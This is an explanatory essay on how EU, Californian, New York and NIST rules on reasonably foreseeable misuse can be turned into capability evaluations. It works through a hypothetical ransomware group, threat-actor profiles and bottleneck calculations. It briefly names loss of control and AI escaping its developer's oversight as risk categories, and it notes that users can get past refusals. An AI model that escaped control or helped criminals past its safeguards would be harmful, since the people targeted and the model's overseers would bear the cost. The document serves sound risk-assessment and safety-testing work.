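# Turning reasonably foreseeable misuse into something capability evaluations can measure

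## What the law means by reasonably foreseeable misuse

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is the use of a product outside its intended purpose in ways that anyone with ordinary knowledge of human behaviour would expect. The phrase comes from product safety law, which requires manufacturers to design for customers who ignore the manual as well as those who follow it. Legislators have since included the idea in laws on artificial intelligence, and companies that develop the most capable AI models must now anticipate harmful uses, assess the risk and report their findings.

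An engineer can list most of the foreseeable misuses of a power drill in an afternoon and complete the list from accident records. People will drill without eye protection, hold the workpiece in one hand, stir paint with the bit or leave the drill where a child can reach it. There is no such list for a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. One model may draft letters, write software, explain chemistry and carry out tasks online, and a fraudster can use each of those abilities as easily as a clerk can. The laws require developers to foresee the harm that may result, but they contain very little on how to measure it.

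Suppose a small criminal group uses a general-purpose model to help it extort a mid-sized manufacturing firm with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That misuse is clearly foreseeable. It is harder to say whether a given law requires the developer to test for it, and the answer differs between the EU and California.

### The product-safety origin

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a machine in a way not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". International standards use the same definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for the committees that write safety standards, extends it to all products and systems and includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities among the users whose behaviour a supplier must predict. ISO 12100, the general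 standard on machine safety, gives examples such as lapses of concentration, reflex reactions when a machine malfunctions, shortcuts to save effort, and pressure to keep a line running.

The test is objective, so misuse counts as reasonably foreseeable if a competent designer would have thought of it, even if the manufacturer's own designers did not.

Two later standards address how far foreseeable misuse includes deliberate conduct. ISO 14971, on medical devices, notes that foreseeable misuse may be intentional or unintentional. A nurse who silences a monitor's alarm because it rings too often is misusing the monitor intentionally, but doesn't mean to harm anyone. ISO 21448, on driving automation, covers drivers who misunderstand the system or trust it too much, but excludes "feature abuse", which is deliberate action that clearly violates the intended use.

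Criminals therefore fit this tradition poorly. Its typical misuser is an ordinary customer who is tired, hurried or curious, and whose habits change little from year to year. An extortionist chooses a target and changes method when something fails. Extortion also takes considerable skill, while a machine operator can get hurt through carelessness alone, and whether a criminal succeeds may depend on what the model can do for him. An AI developer has to predict how people will behave and also find out how much the model adds to the ability of someone who already means harm.

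### Misuse of an AI system with an intended purpose

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, describes the EU's AI Act of 2024 as product safety legislation "at heart", and its definition of misuse fits that description. Article 3(13), in the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page, covers use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The drafters replaced "readily predictable", the phrase in the machinery rules, with "reasonably foreseeable", which makes the definition nearly circular. They also covered misuse arising from interaction with other systems, which may themselves be AI systems. This addition matters more now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and deal with one another.

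The definition depends on the intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, sets that purpose in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has a written purpose and can list the ways a hurried recruiter might depart from it.

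Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or policing, to run a risk-management process throughout each system's life and to estimate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The process aims to mitigate "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

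None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, kept the wording of Article 9 but postponed its starting date. The duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They also moved AI in machinery back under the machinery rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements.

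One of the 2026 amendments has applied since 2 December 2026, and it comes closer than Article 9 to something a tester could check. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system has some other purpose still breaches the ban if the system's design or abilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Testers can check whether an outcome is reproducible by seeing whether a second person gets the same result. According to the recital that explains the ban, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even against foreseeable attempts to get round them.

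Under the same recital, providers may develop the underlying technical ability, but releasing it without adequate protection is a breach. Which corrections count as reasonable after release depends partly on how the provider distributed the system. This is a concession to open-source releases, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because their developers can no longer monitor or withdraw them.

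### Foreseeable effects of a general-purpose model

The definition of misuse applies to AI systems. A general-purpose model is not yet a system, and other firms will give it a purpose when they build products on it. For the most advanced models, the Act therefore refers instead to systemic risk. Article 3(65), in the Future of Life Institute text, describes this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on society at large, fundamental rights, or public health, safety and security. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms and users that depend on the model.

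Here the effect must be foreseeable, whereas in Article 3(13) it is the behaviour. The developer no longer needs to show that a use departs from a stated purpose, which helps because a general-purpose model hardly has one. But the developer must trace how an ability of the model could lead to damage in the world.

The definition of systemic risk does not contain the word "misuse". The word appears in the Act's own explanation of that term, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. The recital lists conditions of misuse among the influences on systemic risk and potential intentional misuse among the concerns. It also singles out the ways a model can lower barriers to entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help find and exploit weaknesses in software. Recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own, but a developer who left criminals out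 of the analysis would still struggle to reconcile that omission with Recital 110.

The ransomware case fits the definition only in part. One extortion of one manufacturer has no significant impact on the EU market. Whether the risk is systemic depends on whether the same model would give the same help to hundreds of such groups, or would let a group of that size attack a hospital network or a port. A developer therefore has to assess the whole class of cases that this one represents.

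Article 55 sets out the duties. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarises them as evaluating the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assessing and mitigating those risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Act presumes that a model falls under these duties if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how to carry out the duties, which is fair, because Article 55 doesn't specify which misuses to evaluate or how good a result has to be.

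### How the Code of Practice gets from a risk to an estimate

The EU addresses that vagueness with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, turns Article 55 into a procedure of numbered measures for companies that sign the code. Measures 2.1 to 3.5 cover the steps from identifying a risk to estimating its size.

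Measure 2.1 is about finding the risks. Signatories draw up their own list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using what they know about similar models, past incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which of them are systemic. Whatever the outcome, they must also assess four risks that the Code specifies:

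- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, in the sense of large-scale sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Loss of control mostly concerns the model's own behaviour, while the other items mostly concern what people do with it. Under the Code, a model can worsen the risks from weapons and cyber offence by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the impact they achieve. These effects need different tests, because an evaluator has to consider people who would otherwise fail when measuring the first and people who are already competent when measuring the second. The ransomware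 group is mainly an example of lowered barriers.

The list of four risks is a minimum. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights alongside them as an example of large-scale harm that providers must address. A signatory that assessed only the four could therefore miss a harm it must address.

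Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk. The signatory decides how many scenarios to use and how detailed to make them. The Code's glossary adds only that a scenario is one in which the risk might materialise. The drafters were much more exact about the theft of a model's parameters. They described the outside attackers a developer must at least be able to resist as roughly ten experienced professionals with good attack infrastructure and no prior access to the company, who spend several months and up to a million euros on the operation. They gave no such profile for people who misuse the model, so two developers can test the same risk against very different criminals and both comply.

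Once they have scenarios, signatories collect what the Code calls model-independent information under Measure 3.1. Suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts, and market analyses of what other available models can do. In the ransomware case, the developer learns at this stage how such groups work, how often they fail, and what help they can already get elsewhere.

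Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. Signatories must use the information gathered under Measure 3.1 to design them. Examples include question sets, practical tasks, simulations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and trials with human participants. Signatories must also include open-ended testing to catch abilities that nobody thought to look for. An appendix requires evaluators to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the misusers in the relevant scenario could. That rule depends entirely on Measure 2.2, because evaluators have no standard for how hard to try if the scenario is vague about the misusers' skill and patience.

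Measure 3.3 calls for risk modelling, which uses the same scenarios to trace the pathways by which the harm could come about. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity. A signatory may give this estimate as a percentage range and a sum in euros, as a grid entry such as "unlikely but high-impact", or as the word "moderate". A regulator would struggle to compare estimates given in such different formats.

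Signatories carry out Measure 3.5 alongside the other measures and continue it after release. They gather evidence on how people use the model from user feedback, incident reports, public forums, known malware and independent researchers, and use it to update the analysis. The steps in the Code are meant to overlap and repeat, so a new incident can lead a developer to reconsider a scenario it had dismissed. Signatories decide separately whether the resulting risk is acceptable, using tiers they defined beforehand and a safety margin.

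In the Code, foreseeability also covers future developments. Signatories estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and the recitals call for extrapolating current trends when identifying risks. A developer assessing this year's model therefore may not ignore next year's.

Elsewhere, foreseeability works in the developer's favour. A developer can skip the independent external evaluations if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. One condition is that the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario. On its own, this condition would favour developers who consider fewer scenarios. The other conditions reduce this problem. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks,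 and there must be no known differences or other grounds for thinking the risk has materially grown.

### Who has signed, and what regulators now do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which is not on the list, refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Article 55 still applies to Meta, which has to show compliance another way.

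Signing the Code gives providers less legal protection than some early commentary suggested. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offered a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof of compliance. However, a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendments states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Signatories benefit in practice because the European Commission concentrates on whether they keep to the Code, which makes supervision more predictable and cuts paperwork. A signatory whose scenarios are poor can still be in breach of the Act.

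The number of companies these duties cover is less certain than the list suggests. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs of its safety chapter wrote that they had drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it so that the duties continue to apply only to the most advanced models.

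The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now request documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order measures to reduce risk and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* page, and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

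The AI Office used the mildest of these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information. The requests included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that more than 30 providers received one, mostly firms that were not already in informal contact with the Office. Cornelißen adds that the Commission can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules. A developer that cannot explain why it tested some misuses and left out others now has reason to worry about being asked.

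### California, New York and NIST

Two American states take a different approach to writing foreseeability into law, one that includes a numerical threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to the Californian text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

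| | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be foreseeable | Negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | A material risk that the model will materially contribute to a catastrophe | As in California |
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | As in California |
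| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | As in California |
| Testing | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | Assessment against capability thresholds that the developer sets and publishes | As in California |

The Californian definition also limits how the catastrophe may come about. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

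The ransomware case is not covered, for two reasons. The criminals direct the operation themselves, so human oversight is present, and the loss to one mid-sized firm is far below a billion dollars. On an ordinary reading of "single incident", losses from separate attacks can't be added together. A thousand extortions at two million dollars each would cost two billion dollars, but none would reach the threshold. EU law supports the opposite conclusion, because a risk's ability to spread at scale is part of what makes it systemic.

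Unlike the European texts, SB 53 has a rule for comparing a model with other sources of information. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broad, general-purpose model. A developer is therefore answerable for what its model adds to what people could already find in a library or through a search engine. The exclusion does not apply just because another developer's model would supply the same information.

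Neither state prescribes a test. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk and use outside assessors. They must also publish summaries of their assessments with each new frontier model. A developer could satisfy much of this with a weak method if it described the method honestly and followed it faithfully, but the disclosure would give outsiders a chance to see that the method is weak.

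*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance, but it is closer to a working procedure than any of the statutes. It advises developers to anticipate misuse before building a model, using threat profiles that pair a kind of actor with a harmful use. It then advises them to measure the risk, manage it before release and respond to misuse that appears afterwards. The second public draft, from January 2025, added detail on chemical, biological and cyber misuse and gave more prominence to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible.

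### What makes a misuse testable

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what users do with it. Evaluators give the model a series of tasks and whatever tools the test allows, run each task several times, and score the results against a standard fixed beforehand. A model may be able to find a flaw in a company's software but refuse when a user asks it to. Refusals are one of the safeguards that stop or limit misuse, along with filters, monitoring and restricted access. Because a determined user may get past a refusal, evaluators measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. They also have to draw those abilities out, which is called elicitation, because a model given poor instructions or no tools will seem less capable than it is. Without elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

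Evaluators can test for a misuse once someone has specified an actor, the steps, the help the model gives, a baseline and a harm. "Criminals could use the model for hacking" is too vague to test. In the ransomware case, the actor might be three people, one of whom can program, with a few thousand euros, two months to spare and no ties to a larger gang. They have to choose a firm, get into its network, gain enough control to lock its files, and then negotiate and collect the ransom. The model might help by giving guidance whenever the group gets stuck inside the network. The baseline is what the same three people could achieve without this model, using search engines, criminal forums and other models. The harm is the ransom and a factory standing idle for two weeks. Together, these five parts make up a risk scenario, and critics can dispute each of them.

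The scenario also shows where to test. Without the model, the group would most likely fail at one step, the bottleneck. Suppose that step is gaining control of the network. A model that writes ransom notes then changes little, because the group could already write them, but a modest improvement at the bottleneck could turn a failed attempt into a successful one. Evaluators cannot test this by breaking into a real firm, so they use a proxy task, a safe substitute for the harmful step, such as an exercise on a simulated company network. Before the results are in, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which it must add safeguards or stop.

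A score on a proxy task describes the model, but the law concerns harm to people. Relating the two requires estimates of uplift and expected harm. Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than at the baseline, and measuring it directly takes trials with human participants. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. These inputs are uncertain, and a capability evaluation mainly informs the probability. It cannot show how many groups will try, and in the ransomware case that number may matter more than anything the evaluators measure.

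## Choosing which misuses to test

Developers choose which misuses to test through threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what damage would follow. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind applies it to AI. The analysts write realistic accounts of the most plausible routes to harm and estimate the damage, so that evaluators know which abilities to look for. The work has six steps:

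1. List the harms the model could contribute to, and decide which are foreseeable and serious enough to examine.
2. Name the threat actor, meaning the person or group who misuses the model, and describe their skill, money, time and organisation.
3. Write down the steps that lead from the actor's decision to the harm.
4. Find the bottleneck, where the actor would most likely fail.
5. State what the model would contribute, at the bottleneck and elsewhere.
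6. Write all of this up as a risk scenario.

Analysts usually go through the steps more than once, because a change of actor can move the bottleneck.

### When a misuse is foreseeable

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combined types of actor, target and attack method to produce 560 possible scenarios for cyberattacks alone. They kept combinations that have been common in the past and dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. They then favoured scenarios in which a language model would help most, and added a few with little precedent. Cybersecurity specialists checked the selection.

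That procedure narrows a field of harm that someone has already picked. Neither it nor the statutes determine whether a given misuse is reasonably foreseeable. A developer could apply any of four tests, and each produces a different list of misuses.

The narrowest test counts a misuse as foreseeable only if it has already happened. Fraud, sexual images of real people and ransomware all qualify, and nobody can dismiss such a list as speculation. But the test excludes every new kind of harm, including most of the catastrophes that legislators had in mind. The result also depends on how the analyst words the misuse. Criminals have extorted companies with ransomware many times, but a developer who wanted to leave this misuse out could describe it more specifically, as extortion by three amateurs whom a model guided through the victim's network, and say that it had no precedent.

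If attempts count as well as successes, the list also includes failed plots and abandoned weapons programmes. Failures are useful evidence because they show what people wanted to do and often where they got stuck. The EU's Code of Practice already tells signatories to consider near misses. However, records omit attempts that nobody noticed, as well as people who never tried because they expected to fail. A capable model is especially likely to change what people in this second group do.

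A developer can include them by looking for known actors with a motive. Some of these actors have also had money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the cost of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme at about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The Japanese sect released the nerve agent in 1995. But selecting by motive alone would include too many misuses, since somebody would like to cause almost any harm an analyst can name. It would also leave out misuses that nobody wants yet because they have never been possible, just as no fraudster planned to phone parents in their child's voice before software could copy voices.

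The remaining criterion is whether the misuse needs only the next expected gain in capability. Shah and colleagues plan for abilities that could plausibly arise "during the next several scales", meaning the next few increases in computing power and research effort, and put off anything more advanced. This includes harms that nobody has attempted if models are already close to making them feasible, but excludes harms that would require a sudden leap in capability. They accept that gap because they expect abilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort. If they are wrong, the criterion will miss the most surprising dangers. Developers also have an incentive to forecast slow progress, because doing so shortens the list of misuses to test.

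The tests work best together. A recorded success or attempt should be enough to put a misuse on the list. Without a record, a developer should require both a motive and a capability nearly within reach, because either one alone would include very unlikely harms. The ransomware case qualifies on its record if the developer describes it broadly. It also qualifies on the combined test, since the motive is money and the group lacks only one important skill.

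### Rare catastrophes and common harms

Developers can't run an expensive evaluation for every foreseeable misuse, and specialists disagree about which ones to prioritize. Shah and colleagues limit their work to harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. They agree that other risks matter but argue that nobody can wait to observe a severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. Most companies have similar priorities. According to Zhang, nearly all published safety policies set capability thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

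Critics reply that this approach neglects people whom AI is already harming, such as victims of fraud and of sexual abuse imagery. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes deepfake fraud, misleading information and cyberattacks as growing in number and variety. A model could pass every test for catastrophic misuse and still make all of these problems worse once released.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the following five years. They used a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a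 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

The experts estimated a 21 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval: 15.1 to 27.5 percent) that cyberattacks and weapons, treated as one category, would cause a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 12 percent. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new countermeasures, and all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance with them.

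Each expert also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Of the experts, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent chose concentration of power, and 22.1 percent chose large-scale disinformation and surveillance, the three most common choices. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent at most, so the experts had preferences but were far from agreement.

These results support giving weapons and cyberattacks priority, but they are weaker grounds for ignoring fraud because the ranking depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Spread over five years, the higher threshold comes to $20 billion a year, and one participant wrote that AI financial scams already exceed that. Whether fraud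 looks catastrophic therefore depends on whether many small losses can be added up, as EU law allows, or the harm must come from a single disaster, as California's law requires.

The percentages are also opinions. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Their broad categories also group a state's autonomous weapons programme with a lone criminal using an off-the-shelf tool. They placed humiliating or sexual imagery under fraud and scams, but child sexual abuse material under toxic content. The study therefore has no separate figure for sexual abuse imagery, the harm that critics often cite.

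The choice is easier for capability evaluations than for safety work as a whole, because a capability evaluation is most informative when nobody knows whether the model can do the task. Models can already write convincing scam emails, so a developer will learn more about that misuse by testing safeguards and monitoring how people use the model. It is less clear whether a model can help an amateur through the hard part of making a weapon, and waiting for evidence from real use would be reckless. Most capability testing should therefore focus on severe harms.

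Common harms still need other kinds of testing, and the law sometimes gives developers no choice. For example, the EU's new ban on AI systems that produce nonconsensual sexual images applies regardless of how a developer ranks that harm. A common harm can also become worth a capability evaluation again when models gain a new ability, such as imitating a particular person in live video.

### Describing the threat actor

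After choosing a misuse, a developer has to decide who commits it. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes this actor using six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table compares Zhang's example, a small criminal group, with the three people in the ransomware case.

| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Zhang's criminal group | The ransomware group |
|---|---|---|---|
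| Technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI models | Types prompts into existing services; redefines what is possible | Builds tools and workflows around models | Can run a downloaded model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | The same |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few who share all the work; an institution of 100 or more | Five people with an informal leader | Three people who share all the work |
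| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources; large, lasting facilities | Purpose-built and under its own control | Publicly available resources |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day; over six months | A day to a week | One to six months |

Both groups are small, want money, and know about the same amount about hacking. Zhang's group has better equipment and far more money, but plans to finish within a week. The three amateurs have time but few other resources. An evaluator who described both groups as "low-skilled criminals" would leave out those differences.

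Zhang based several of the tiers on records of real attacks. The financial tiers, for example, draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers draw on how long terrorists spent planning attacks and how long cyber intruders stayed in a network before being detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. The cyber figure leaves out any preparation before the intrusion, which may have taken weeks, so it probably understates how patient the intruders are.

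The scheme also leaves room for disagreement. Zhang describes the criminal group's AI skill as "intermediate" but places it one tier above "intermediate". The group rents its infrastructure, yet Zhang puts it in a tier for actors who own theirs. If the scheme's own designer has trouble applying it consistently, independent analysts will sometimes profile the same actor differently, though six explicit entries are still easier to challenge than a single adjective. The attributes cover only what actors are able to do, so a developer has to record their motives and how many of them there are separately.

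### What developers' policies say about the actor

Few developers publish a description this detailed. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from twelve developers' safety policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026.

Magic, which develops AI for programming, had the most precise description. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Other policies describe the actor's skill but give no budget or deadline. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker, for example, has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, while OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic mentions people with undergraduate science degrees in connection with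 weapons, but describes no actor for cyberattacks. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology.

Elsewhere the policies use brief labels for the actor. Google DeepMind writes of "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta of "low and moderate skill actors". Microsoft explains its skill levels for weapons in terms of education, but its cyberattack section mentions only a "low-skilled actor". Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no actor. DeepSeek and MiniMax are not among the twelve, and Zhang notes that major open-weight developers like these have largely not made such disclosures. This gap is serious because a developer that misjudges the actor cannot recall an open-weight model.

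A company's internal documents may be more specific than its public policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, quotes one developer as saying its scenarios cover state and non-state actors and distinguish between high and low skill levels. For security reasons, the developer publishes the list only in general terms. The reviewers approved of the list but wanted more detail on how each harm would occur, with sensitive information removed, so that outside experts could check the reasoning.

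### RAND's five tiers

Many analysts use a ready-made scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND drew it up in 2024 to describe attackers who might steal an AI model, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce its definitions of five levels of operational capacity (OC):

- OC1: one person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000;
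- OC2: one broadly capable security professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 and some personal infrastructure;
- OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million and major attack infrastructure, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access;
- OC4: 100 people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million and the support of a state;
- OC5: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion and infrastructure that a state has developed over decades.

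The EU's Code, in its rules on the theft of model parameters, describes outside attackers who closely resemble those at level OC3. Murray and colleagues apply the OC scale to people who misuse a model to attack someone else, which makes their scenarios easy to compare with other work.

The disadvantage of RAND's scale is that each tier fixes skill, money and time together. The three amateurs have roughly the money and time of OC2, but none of them has the skill it requires. Their skill is closer to OC1, which allows only several days, so an analyst who picks either tier will misstate their skill or their time. RAND's scale is useful for a first sorting of scenarios, but Zhang's attributes are better for designing the test.

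### How the choice of actor changes the result

Evaluators often let a model attempt a task several times, such as five for "pass@5" or a hundred for "pass@100", and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Zhang asks which measure better reflects the time and money an actor can spend, and the choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

Suppose a model completes an exercise on a simulated company network in 3 percent of attempts, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if the chance of at least one success reaches 50 percent. That chance is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14 percent, for an actor who can make five attempts, which is below the threshold, but 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent, for an actor who can make a hundred, which is far above it. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. On a real network, a failed attempt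 may alert the defenders, so the number of attempts to assume also depends on the target.

The actor's knowledge matters as much as persistence. Another of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and has been planning for months. This person already knows the answers to textbook questions and would gain little from a model that answers them perfectly, but might gain a great deal from help with planning and logistics. A novice could have the opposite needs. Zhang therefore suggests testing the researcher's case with planning tasks and expert participants, and the criminal group's case with knowledge questions and work over several sessions.

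Assuming a stronger actor is not always the more cautious choice. Experts can get more out of a model but need less from it, while novices need the most help and may fail even when they get it. The greatest danger may come from people who are just short of succeeding on their own. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Results for a state program are weak evidence about three people without a laboratory, and vice versa, so a developer should test at least two actor profiles for any serious harm.

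The developer should choose the actor before testing starts, because that choice can determine the result. Otherwise, a developer that gets an unwelcome score could revise the actor's profile afterwards, for example by assuming less patient criminals. Zhang compares choosing in advance to medical researchers registering their analysis plan before they see the data, and proposes that an independent body check each evaluation against the profile.

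### From the attack steps to the bottleneck

For cyberattacks, analysts can start from existing descriptions of how attacks unfold. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK, a much more detailed catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics attackers have used in real incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, uses ATT&CK to model scenarios including ransomware attacks on small and large companies.

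Both frameworks are retrospective, and Zhang considers them better suited to investigating an incident than to predicting what people who have not yet acted might do. They are still good checklists, but an analyst also has to consider whether the model makes other routes practical. Some kinds of misuse have no comparable checklist, so analysts studying them have to rely more on case histories and specialists.

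Analysts must also decide how finely to divide the attack. Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can estimate its chance of success, and leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary. Finer steps are easier to match with particular tests, but each division also commits the analyst to one route, and a real attacker may find another.

Once the steps are listed, an evaluator can calculate which one is the bottleneck. Suppose the three amateurs, without the model, have a 90 percent chance of finding a suitable firm, a 40 percent chance of then getting into its network, a 10 percent chance of gaining enough control to lock its files, and a 50 percent chance of collecting a ransom after that. Their overall chance is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.8 percent. A model that made collecting the ransom certain would double this to 3.6 percent, while one that made gaining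 control certain would raise it tenfold, to 18 percent.

Making a step certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p, where p is the step's original chance of success, so a model could raise the overall chance most by helping with the least reliable step. A model's help can also change which step is least reliable. If a model raised the chance of gaining control to 60 percent, getting into the network would become the least reliable step, and evaluators would need a different test for the next model.

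Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and instead defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. A step can be a bottleneck by this definition but not by one based on probability. For example, the amateurs might spend weeks searching for a suitable firm but rarely fail to find one. A model that did the searching would barely improve their chance of success against any one firm, but it would let them attack more firms.

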